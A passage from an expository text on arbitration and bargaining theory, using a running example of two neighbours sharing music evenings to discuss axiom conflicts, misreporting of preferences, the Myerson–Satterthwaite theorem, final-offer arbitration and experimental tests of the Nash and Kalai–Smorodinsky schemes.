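The equal-gains scheme passes this test only because it wastes half a unit after tails. If the arbiter gives that half unit to party 1, the average award after the toss rises to (1, 0.75), and party 1 would rather wait.

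### From a contradiction to a scheme

When an arbiter finds that a list of axioms is contradictory, there are three things to do.

1. **Find the smallest set of axioms that conflict.** Remove the axioms one at a time. If the rest are still contradictory without an axiom, leave it out. Stop when removing any one of those that remain would make the others consistent, which one shows by naming a scheme that satisfies them.
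2. **Ask which of these axioms the dispute supports least.** Look for a weaker version before giving the axiom up completely.
3. **Name the scheme that is left.** Work out its awards in a few extreme cases to see what giving up the axiom costs.

Suppose the arbiter wants weak efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, independence, and concavity, which ensures that neither party has a reason to wait. By Myerson's theorem, efficiency, independence, and concavity leave only utilitarian and egalitarian schemes with fixed weights. Rescaling one party's payoffs changes what these schemes award unless one party has all the weight, and symmetry rules that out. The five axioms therefore conflict, but any four are consistent. For each axiom the arbiter might drop, the table gives a scheme that satisfies the other four, with Luke's share of the nights starting from the security levels.

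| Axiom dropped | Scheme | Luke's share |
|---|---|---|
| Concavity | Nash | 38.9% |
| Independence | Perles–Maschler | 50% |
| Scale invariance | Equal gains | 64.5% |
| Symmetry | One man decides | 0% or 100% |
| Weak efficiency | Always disagree | none agreed |

For Luke and Matthew, concavity is the easiest axiom to give up, because nothing about their evenings is uncertain and so neither man can gain by waiting for news. The lack of a common unit for their enjoyment is a reason to keep scale invariance, and the fact that they are two individuals in similar positions supports symmetry. Without concavity, the arbiter would use Nash's scheme.

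If the landlord might soundproof the wall in the spring, the date of the hearing would matter, and the arbiter would have a reason to give up independence instead. In a dispute about money between two firms of similar size, scale invariance has the weakest support, because dollars already provide a common unit.

The arbiter should choose which axiom to drop before working out the awards. Luke would get about 40 more nights a year if the arbiter dropped independence instead of concavity, so once he has seen the table he will probably argue that the landlord is about to call the builders.

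## Arbitrating when the parties can misreport their preferences

The awards so far depend on the arbiter knowing both parties' utilities. In practice the arbiter has to ask, and each party knows that its answers will affect the award. Luce and Raiffa pointed out in 1957 that this creates a new game, in which each party works out how best to falsify or exaggerate its tastes. They thought a successful arbiter has to uncover at least part of the truth.

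Luke could lie about how much he enjoys Matthew's playing. He might say that listening to Matthew is only as good as a one-in-six chance of playing alone, when he really values it as much as an even chance. The arbiter would then record Matthew's solo as worth 2 to Luke instead of 4, which is no better than silence. Under Nash's product rule, starting from the security levels, Luke's share of the nights rises from 38.9% to 51.4%, because the arbiter now believes he gains nothing by listening. If Luke claims he would rather play over the trumpet than listen to it, and the arbiter records a 0, he gets 58.6%.

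Matthew can also misreport his preferences. If he claims that Luke's solo is worth 2 to him instead of 3, and Luke reports that Matthew's solo is worth 2 to him, each man gets half the nights.

### Hiding a dislike of risk

Kıbrıs describes tariff talks in which the European Union's utility from a tariff r is 1 − r. Nash's scheme sets r at ½ if the candidate country's utility is r, but at ⅓ if the candidate dislikes risk and its utility is √r.

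The difference arises because the product rule balances percentage gains against percentage losses. At a tariff of ½, raising the tariff by 1% of its value raises √r by only 0.5% but lowers the EU's utility by 1%. The tariff therefore has to fall to ⅓, where the two percentages are equal.

A cautious candidate can avoid this by reporting its utility as r instead of √r, which raises its true utility from 0.58 to 0.71. The tariffs for each pair of reports show that the EU has the same incentive.

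| | EU reports 1 − r | EU reports √(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports r | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Candidate reports √r | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Under Nash's scheme, each side does better by appearing indifferent to risk, whatever the other side reports. Multiplying all of one's reported utilities by a positive constant does not help, because the outcome does not depend on the scale of either side's utilities.

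The Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme creates the same incentive, as Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's 1981 work on risk aversion implies.

### What both parties report in equilibrium

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two risk-averse or risk-neutral parties who divide a single good under Nash's scheme. Each party's best report is the least risk-averse one that the arbiter allows, whatever the other party reports. Both therefore claim that their utility is proportional to the amount they get, and the arbiter divides the good equally.

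The poor person who gets only $25 of the $100 under Nash's scheme can get $50 by claiming not to mind risk. The lie removes what critics found unfair about the scheme. It also makes the arbiter's questions pointless, because the arbiter splits the money equally whatever the parties' real attitudes to risk.

The result depends on the arbiter refusing reports from people who claim to enjoy risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) drops that restriction and uses a coin toss to decide who gets everything if the two reports do not produce a convex payoff region. In Gómez's example, which has the same payoffs as the tariff talks with a cautious candidate, every tariff from ¼ to ½ is now an equilibrium outcome, because both sides do at least as well in that range as they would from the coin toss.

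The party that reports first has an advantage. Nash's scheme gives each party at least half of its best possible gain, measured by its own report. Suppose the EU commits itself to a report that rates a tariff of ¼ only as good as an even chance of no tariff. This report works as a demand, because the arbiter then cannot set a tariff above ¼ unless the talks end in the coin toss, which is no better for the candidate.

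When the parties divide several goods, they can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) found that the outcome of an equal-income market can always arise in equilibrium. In such a market, both parties start with the same income and buy what they truly like best at prices that clear the market. The result holds for a class of schemes that includes Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme.

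For example, suppose A and B are dividing 12 apples and 12 bananas. A prefers apples and B prefers bananas. If each started with six of each fruit, they would trade one for one until A had 8 apples and 4 bananas and B had the reverse. In the misreporting game, they can reach the same division if both claim to value the two fruits equally and not to mind risk. The arbiter then gives each 12 pieces of fruit, and a tie-breaking rule decides which ones.

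Neither party can gain by changing their report. Whatever A reports, the scheme gives B at least 12 pieces, half of what B claims to want. That leaves at most 12 for A, and the 12 that A likes best are 8 apples and 4 bananas. The same argument applies to B.

An arbiter may find this reassuring, because both parties could afford the same bundles, so neither prefers the other's, and because the choice between the two schemes no longer matters. But the misreporting game also has equilibria in which the parties report more complicated utilities, and Sobel's result does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

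When both parties report honestly, Nash's scheme gives each at least half of its best possible gain, so neither can more than double its gain by lying instead. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves a similar limit for any number of voters who divide a budget by the product rule. Even a group of voters who lie together cannot more than double the utility of every member. In such votes, no fair and efficient rule can prevent all profitable lies.

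A mediator can also ask the parties for less information. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025), the mediator asks each party only in which direction it would like to move from the current proposal, so exaggerating the strength of one's preferences has no effect. The paper proves that no procedure based on such answers alone can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky award, and proposes a different solution. The answers would tell a mediator little about Luke and Matthew, however, because at every division of the nights Luke wants more and Matthew wants him to have fewer.

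### Making honesty an equilibrium

The arbiter can choose a rule under which neither party gains by lying, rather than try to detect lies. A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting honestly when it expects the other to do so.

The revelation principle shows that an arbiter loses nothing by considering only rules under which honest reporting is an equilibrium. For any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, the arbiter can ask both parties for their private information, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains that a party that gained by lying to the arbiter would also have gained by acting on the same lie in the original procedure, which would then not have been in equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background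 paper for that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard with the first version in 1973 and several researchers, including Roger Myerson in 1979, with extending it to parties who are uncertain about each other.

Myerson's 1979 article applied the principle to arbitration. The arbiter narrows the payoff region to the expected payoffs that incentive-compatible rules can produce, then applies a version of the product rule. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, later derived a generalization of Nash's solution from three axioms. One is a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and another concerns a random dictatorship, in which chance decides which party sets the terms.

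### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The smaller region can exclude every fully efficient outcome. Suppose the landlord gives Matthew the sole right to make music between nine and ten, and Luke may buy it. Each man knows what the right is worth to him for a month, but the other knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. For the outcome to be efficient, Luke must get the right whenever he values it more than Matthew does.

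The arbiter can make honest reporting each man's best strategy by charging Luke the value that Matthew reports and paying Matthew the value that Luke reports. A man's report then affects whether the sale happens but not the price he pays or receives, so he has no reason to misreport. But if the right is worth $40 to Matthew and $60 to Luke, Luke pays $40, Matthew receives $60, and the arbiter has to supply the other $20. On average the arbiter pays $16.67, which equals the whole expected gain from trade.

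Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer rule would need a smaller subsidy here. Their theorem says that no procedure can guarantee an efficient result under the following conditions:

- One party owns an indivisible object and the other may buy it.
- Both are neutral about risk, and their utility is proportional to money.
- Each knows only its own value. The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a range.
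- The ranges overlap, so the buyer may value the object more or less than the seller does.
- Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the dispute pays a subsidy.

Without a subsidy, Luke and Matthew do best to trade only when Luke's value exceeds Matthew's by at least $25. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the midpoint if Luke's is higher. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, Matthew asks for $25 plus two thirds of his value, and Luke offers $8.33 plus two thirds of his. If Matthew's value is $30 and Luke's is $70, Matthew asks for $45, Luke offers $55, and they trade at $50. If the values are $40 and $60, Matthew asks for $51.67 and Luke offers $48.33, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of $20.

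An arbiter could instead announce a price of $50 and let each man accept or refuse it. Neither man can gain by lying about whether he would accept.

| Procedure | Chance of a sale | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale whenever Luke's value is higher, with a subsidy | 50% | $16.67 |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 28% | $14.06 |
| Fixed price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 |

Private information therefore causes a modest loss in this case, 16% of the possible gain under the best procedure and 25% under the fixed price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median value is below the buyer's, a fixed price can keep the loss to at most half of the possible gain.

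A fair truthful rule can also achieve at least half the total gain of the best truthful rule. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) follows the approach of Myerson's 1979 article, but applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme to the payoffs that truthful rules can produce. That scheme gives each party at least half of its best possible gain, so the total is at least half of the maximum. In the sale of the evening hour, the two men's positions mirror each other, so both schemes pick the best procedure in the table, and each man expects to gain $7.03.

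Relaxing the theorem's conditions can make full efficiency possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave an example in which the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3. At a fixed price of $2, they trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is proportional to money and find that efficient trade is possible if utilities do not depend too strongly on the private information. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the analysis to negotiations over two assets.

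The most useful exception for Luke and Matthew is shared ownership. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) shows that partners can transfer the whole asset to the one who values it most, without a subsidy, as long as none of them owns too large a share at the start. If the landlord gave each man half the evenings instead of giving them all to Matthew, a bidding game could therefore allocate them efficiently without a subsidy, which the sale could not do. The men would have to be willing to pay each other.

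### When the parties know each other

Neighbours may know each other's tastes well even if the arbiter knows nothing about them. Kalai and Rosenthal (1978), in *Arbitration of Two-Party Disputes Under Ignorance*, let the arbiter use each party's report to check the other's. In a simple version, Luke and Matthew each write down both men's payoffs. If the two tables match, the arbiter applies a chosen scheme, and otherwise leaves the men without an agreement. If Matthew tells the truth, Luke can only lose by changing a number, so honesty is an equilibrium.

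The method works with a class of schemes that choose an efficient outcome from a payoff table and give each party at least what it could secure alone. Robert Rosenthal had published an arbitration model for such games in 1976.

The simple version also has dishonest equilibria. If Luke insists on a false table in which he dislikes jazz, Matthew does better by copying it than by having no agreement. Each man can therefore press for the table that suits him, as in Nash's game of simultaneous demands. The method also fails if the two men honestly disagree about what Matthew's solo is worth to Luke.

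Peitler designed a procedure that asks for much less information and removes the bad equilibria. It leads to Peitler's own scheme, which maximises the sum of the parties' fractional gains. With two parties it works as follows:

1. Each party proposes an outcome and states, for each party, what fraction of its best gain the outcome gives. If the proposals are identical, the arbiter carries them out.
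2. If the proposals differ but their fractions have the same total, there is no agreement.
3. If the totals differ, the proposal with the larger total goes to a test. The party that did not make it decides first.
4. Each party may accept the proposal or reject it. A party that rejects it can choose any outcome it likes with a probability equal to its stated fraction, and otherwise there is no agreement.

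Suppose Matthew proposes to play every night and truthfully states fractions of 0.20 for Luke and 1 for himself. Luke proposes to play every night himself and states 1 for himself and 0.5 for Matthew, although Matthew's true fraction is 0.03. Luke's total is larger, so Matthew faces the test. He rejects the proposal because he prefers an even chance of getting whatever he wants to a gain of 0.03. Luke then expects only about 0.10, half of what he would have had by agreeing with Matthew.

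The procedure therefore punishes inflated claims without the arbiter knowing either party's utilities. However, each party must still know the other's utilities, and the procedure cannot produce awards that leave one party with no gain. Peitler proved that no procedure can produce all the awards that the scheme allows.

### Awards based on offers

An arbiter can also ask each party to propose an award rather than report its utilities. Kang Rong's 2012 article *An Axiomatic Approach to Arbitration and its Application in Bargaining Games* treats these offers as part of the dispute. Its main axiom, symmetry in offers, requires a symmetric award whenever the offers are symmetric. Only one arbitration scheme satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and scale invariance.

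One can find the award by rescaling the payoffs so that each party gets 1 from its own offer and 0 from the other's. The award then gives both the same payoff. For Luke and Matthew, whose efficient line is straight, the award is halfway between the offers. If Luke asks for 60% of the nights and Matthew offers 20%, Luke gets 40%.

This gives both sides a reason to make extreme offers. In the tariff talks, the candidate would ask for a tariff of 1 and the EU for 0. If the candidate's utility is √r, the award is a tariff of 0.38, where √r equals 1 − r, the same as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme. Rong proved that patient parties reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome whether they make offers simultaneously or in turn.

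The example also shows that offers are not always enough. When the efficient edge is curved, the arbiter needs the parties' utilities to find the award, and a cautious candidate again gains by hiding its caution. *Fair Allocation When Players' Preferences Are Unknown* (Rong, 2018) proposes a procedure for a similar scheme that works even if the arbiter does not know the parties' preferences.

Arbiters who tend to compromise also encourage extreme offers. Gabuthy (2014) describes the long-standing criticism that such arbiters "chill" negotiations, because each side holds back concessions and exaggerates its claims. Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966, and it is often used in labor disputes. The arbiter must choose one of the two offers without changing it, and picks the one closer to their own view of the right award, so an extreme offer is likely to lose.

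The offers still do not meet. Suppose Luke and Matthew both think the arbiter's view of Luke's fair share is equally likely to be anything from 35% to 55%. If Matthew offers 35%, Luke's offer of x wins whenever the arbiter's view is above the midpoint of 35% and x. A higher x gives Luke more if he wins but lowers his chance of winning, and his expected share is largest at x = 55%. By the same reasoning, Matthew's best reply to 55% is 35%. Each wins half the time, and the arbiter never awards the middle value of 45%. The less the parties know about the arbiter's view, the further apart their offers are. *Convergence analysis for symmetric arbitration games* (2001) confirms that offers do not converge under this procedure, although they do under a variant of it.

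In final-offer arbitration, the award still depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. A party that dislikes risk makes a milder offer, which wins more often but gives it less on average. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, show how to estimate the parties' risk attitudes from past offers and awards.

An arbiter who judges offers by Nash's product needs to know the parties' utilities. Yildiz considers such an arbiter in a model where the parties make offers in turn and may accept them. The outcome is the same as in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, and it approaches the Nash solution as the parties become more patient.

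*Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* (1991) finds that when each party has private information about the merits of the case, the awards reflect those merits only crudely, but the procedure should cost less to run than one that tries to extract all the information. *Optimal Arbitration* compares the two common procedures in the same setting. Conventional arbitration, in which the arbiter may impose any award, is optimal when the parties can transfer utility to each other, for example through payments. Final-offer arbitration is optimal when they cannot and their interests are not too closely aligned, conditions that fit Luke and Matthew as Braithwaite described them.

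People seem to respond to final-offer arbitration roughly as the theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Final Offer Arbitration with Asymmetric Evidence* (Kim, Promi and colleagues, 2025), one side could have a stronger case than the other. Participants asked for more when the arbiter was likely to favour them, but their offers were generally less aggressive than predicted. The offers came closer to the predictions when the arbiter's view was less uncertain.

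## Testing the axioms on people

Researchers have also tested the axioms by watching people bargain and by asking them which divisions are fair. An arbiter's rule need not match what people do, but the arbiter has reason to know how far the two differ.

### Dividing a dollar

In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen describe a mid-1970s experiment in which 60 male undergraduates sat in pairs across a table and talked freely. Each pair got one of three tasks and could take home extra money only if they agreed on how to divide it.

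- Ten pairs divided a dollar.
- Ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that player 1 could get no more than 60 cents.
- Ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent each to player 2.

All thirty pairs split the money equally. In the first two tasks each player took 50 cents. In the third, player 1 took 20 chips and player 2 took 40, so each had 40 cents.

The even split of the dollar is consistent with efficiency and symmetry. The division of the chips contradicts scale invariance, if utility is proportional to money for such small sums. Doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the unit of that player's utility, so Nash's scheme would give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to player 1 and 30 cents to player 2.

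Nydegger and Owen took the capped task as evidence for independence of irrelevant alternatives over monotonicity, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme would have given player 1 only 37.5 cents. But individual monotonicity requires only that player 1's award not fall when the cap is lifted, and an award that stays at 50 cents does not fall. The scheme gave the wrong split because it combines monotonicity with scale invariance. Equal gains, which satisfies both monotonicity and independence, fits all thirty agreements.

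### When the parties know each other's prizes

A defender of scale invariance can reply that cents are not utilities. Roth and Malouf met this objection in an experiment published in 1979, which they describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Their players bargained over lottery tickets instead of money. Each player had their own prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. Without an agreement, neither could win anything. A player's utility is then the chance of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk, and a larger prize only changes the unit.

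The players sat at separate computer terminals and typed messages to opponents they could not identify. Each player knew both prizes in eleven pairs and only their own in eight. The last two columns give player 1's average lead over player 2, in percentage points of the tickets.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could get | Lead when both prizes were known | Lead when each knew only their own |
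|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Under Nash's scheme the lead is zero in every row. Players who knew only their own prizes came close to this. Players who knew both prizes moved towards equal expected winnings, which would have required a lead of 50 points when the prizes differed. The cap on player 2 had little effect when the prizes were equal, although the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme would have given player 1 a lead of 25 points. With unequal prizes, player 1's lead was smaller under the cap, but the leads varied so much from pair to pair that this could be due to chance.

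Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment suggests that people split equally whatever both of them can count, so scale invariance can fail even when they cannot compare their cash winnings. Students played 184 games over chips with a cash value. In half the games, player 1 had to give up two chips for every extra chip that player 2 received, and Nash's scheme would have given player 1 a lead of 37.5 chips. Players who did not know what the other's chips were worth settled on average leads of 2 to 7 chips. When they did know, and player 2's chips were worth three times as much, most agreements fell between equal chips and equal money.

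*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) reports an experiment in which one player could win $20 and the other $5, and the experimenters varied which of them knew both prizes. According to *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982), the agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both. Pairs also failed to agree more often when they were unsure what the other had been told. An arbiter who reveals both sides' stakes in a dispute about money therefore gives the side that stands to win less an argument for a larger share.

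Luke and Matthew can both count evenings, but neither can see how much an evening of music is worth to the other. These results suggest that, left to themselves, they would play on alternate nights, which would give Luke 50% of the evenings instead of the 38.9% that Nash's scheme gives him from the security levels.

### Agreements worse than no agreement

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested more axioms at once. They had 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, play the owners of imaginary chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, and could chat and exchange offers as they liked. Participants earned real money from the eggs their hens laid. The twelve treatments differed in the number of eggs per hen, the tax on earnings above a limit, and the number of hens each farmer would get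 without an agreement.

The efficiency and symmetry axioms fit the results well. About 86% of the pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all 150 hens. In the one treatment with identical farms, 94 of the 105 pairs divided the hens evenly.

Scale invariance failed again. When one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the usual agreement was 50 hens for the first farmer and 100 for the second, so both earned the same. Under scale invariance, each would have had 75. In their 2025 experiments, Navarro and Veszteg traced the failure to changes of unit.

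The taxes tested independence and monotonicity. A tax that applied only above what farmers usually agreed on made no significant difference, as independence requires. In two treatments the limit was low enough to rule out the usual agreement, and the taxed farmer ended up with over 10 units less, where a unit is one euro cent or one yen. Both results support the axioms, but the test of independence is easy to pass. The harmless taxes left equal earnings available, as Nydegger and Owen's cap did, so people who look for an equal split would pass it without caring about independence. Nydegger and Owen had doubts about independence. They imagined two diners who must order the same dish. One prefers steak and the other roast beef, and they might settle on steak. If the waiter then offers shrimp, which the first diner likes least and the second likes best, roast beef becomes the natural compromise,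 although nobody orders the shrimp.

The surprise was individual rationality. Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky, had thought it too obvious to need much argument that nobody would accept less than they could get without an agreement. In one treatment, the farmers would have earned 60 and 120 units without an agreement, and equal earnings meant 100 each. More than half of the agreements in that treatment left one farmer worse off than quitting would have. People were willing to pay for equality, but only up to a point:

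| What the better-placed farmer gave up by accepting equal earnings | Share of agreements with equal earnings |
|---|---|
| 17% of the disagreement payoff | 32% |
| 44% | about 19% |
| 62% | none |

The disagreement point also affected the farmers' shares less than the theory implies. Under Nash's scheme, one more hen in a farmer's disagreement payoff adds half a hen to that farmer's share. In the experiment it usually added about a tenth of a hen, and about three tenths in the most unequal treatments. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, call this failure to use a strong position a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments.

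Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with the awards of several schemes. "Deal-me-out", the rule that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton recommended for outside options, fit best overall. Under this rule, the parties split equally unless one of them could do better without an agreement, in which case that party gets only its disagreement payoff.

| Scheme | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that matched it exactly |
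|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Equal gains | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal earnings | 20.6 | 46% |

The equal split was the most common agreement but the least accurate of these schemes on average, because it was far off in the treatments where one farmer would have had much more than the other without an agreement. A further 84 participants divided tokens instead of hens, with similar results.

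### Dividing for other people

Bargainers have something to gain, so their agreements reflect both what they think is fair and what they can get. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people with no stake how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. The respondents were mostly young applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, and each answered one version of the question at the end of the entrance examination.

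In one version, the men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Smith should clearly have all 12 avocados, so only the grapefruit are in dispute. If Jones gets 8 and Smith gets 4, each has 800 milligrams. If disagreement would leave both men with nothing, the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme gives the same division, but Nash's gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, for 1,200 milligrams against Smith's 600.

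In another version, the numbers measure taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and never buys avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents for either. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also asked about both versions with Smith's numbers cut from 50 to 20.

| What the numbers measure | Smith's number | Respondents | Chose equal benefit | Chose all the grapefruit for Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
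| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |

When Smith's body became worse at using the fruit, most respondents gave him more of it. Equal benefit now required 4 grapefruit for Jones and 8 for Smith. The change in Smith's number is only a change of unit, so it does not affect the division under Nash's scheme or the Kalai–Smorodinsky scheme. When Smith's number fell to 9.1, equal benefit would have left Jones 2 grapefruit, and only 38% of 52 respondents chose it.

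People answered differently when the problem was about needs than when it was about tastes, which counts against welfarism. The payoff region and the disagreement point are the same in both versions, so no scheme that uses only payoffs can match both sets of answers.

The objection also holds when only needs are involved. In a further version, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, but can use it only with half as much of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the avocado vitamin. The payoff region is again the same as in the original version. Of 110 respondents, 37% chose equal benefit and 38% chose the division worth 1,200 to Jones and 600 to Smith, which only 2% had chosen before. That division may have looked fair because it gives each man six avocados, the only fruit both need. One of the original options was left out of this questionnaire by mistake, but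 only 8% had picked it the first time, so its absence can hardly explain the difference.

Some respondents rejected even efficiency. When Jones and Smith differed only in their beliefs about how much vitamin the fruit contained, 34% of 145 respondents gave each man six of each fruit, although both men would have preferred for Jones to trade his avocados for some of Smith's grapefruit.

### Whether a failed description refutes a rule

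Nydegger and Owen pointed out that a subject's irrational behavior does not undermine the logic of an axiom. In Roth and Malouf's chip experiment, 13 of the 177 agreements were inefficient, but that does not mean arbiters should waste chips. Bargainers may also give in because they are tired or shy, and people often go to an arbiter to keep such weaknesses from affecting the outcome.

This defence works less well against the survey, because Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents were acting as arbiters and saying what they thought was just. Yaari and Bar-Hillel believed that a theory of justice should be accepted or rejected on the evidence of such judgements. They borrowed Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which one writes down axioms, finds the rule that satisfies them, compares its results with moral intuitions, and revises the axioms until further changes would do more harm than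 good. At that point one may keep the theory and reject an intuition that conflicts with it, but they thought the study of justice was still far from reaching it.

Quick judgements about hypothetical fruit are weak evidence, and applicants taking an examination may have looked for a correct answer instead of a fair one. But 44 economists and economics students who had several weeks to think about the version with differing beliefs gave answers similar to the applicants'.

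In Luke and Matthew's case, the survey supports Nash's scheme more than the experiments do. Their quarrel is about tastes, and in both taste versions of the survey the most popular answer was the one Nash's scheme gives. That answer also maximizes total benefit, so the survey does not favour Nash's scheme over simply maximizing the total. It is also not always clear to an arbiter whether a dispute is about tastes or needs. If Luke were a professional pianist who had to practise, his evenings would be partly a need.

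An arbiter has a practical reason to consider what people do. Both parties must accept an award that is not binding, and even an arbiter who makes binding awards wants to be hired again. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, the farmer with the weaker position refused to earn less than the other farmer, even when the other's first offer was better than no agreement. Someone who turns down money to avoid an unequal split may well turn down Nash's award.

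That evidence is indirect, because the offers came from opponents who stood to gain from them. A person might accept the same division from an impartial outsider, or under a scheme both parties had chosen before the dispute arose. What people accept also depends on what they expect. Roth and Schoumaker imagined someone who has always got 80% of the money, because every previous opponent was secretly working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows this record would take a risk by demanding more than 20%. In their experiment, bargainers with different expectations got different payoffs, and those expectations could persist. If arbiters in Luke and Matthew's building had used Nash's scheme for years, Luke might expect seven nights in eighteen and see little point in holding out for nine.
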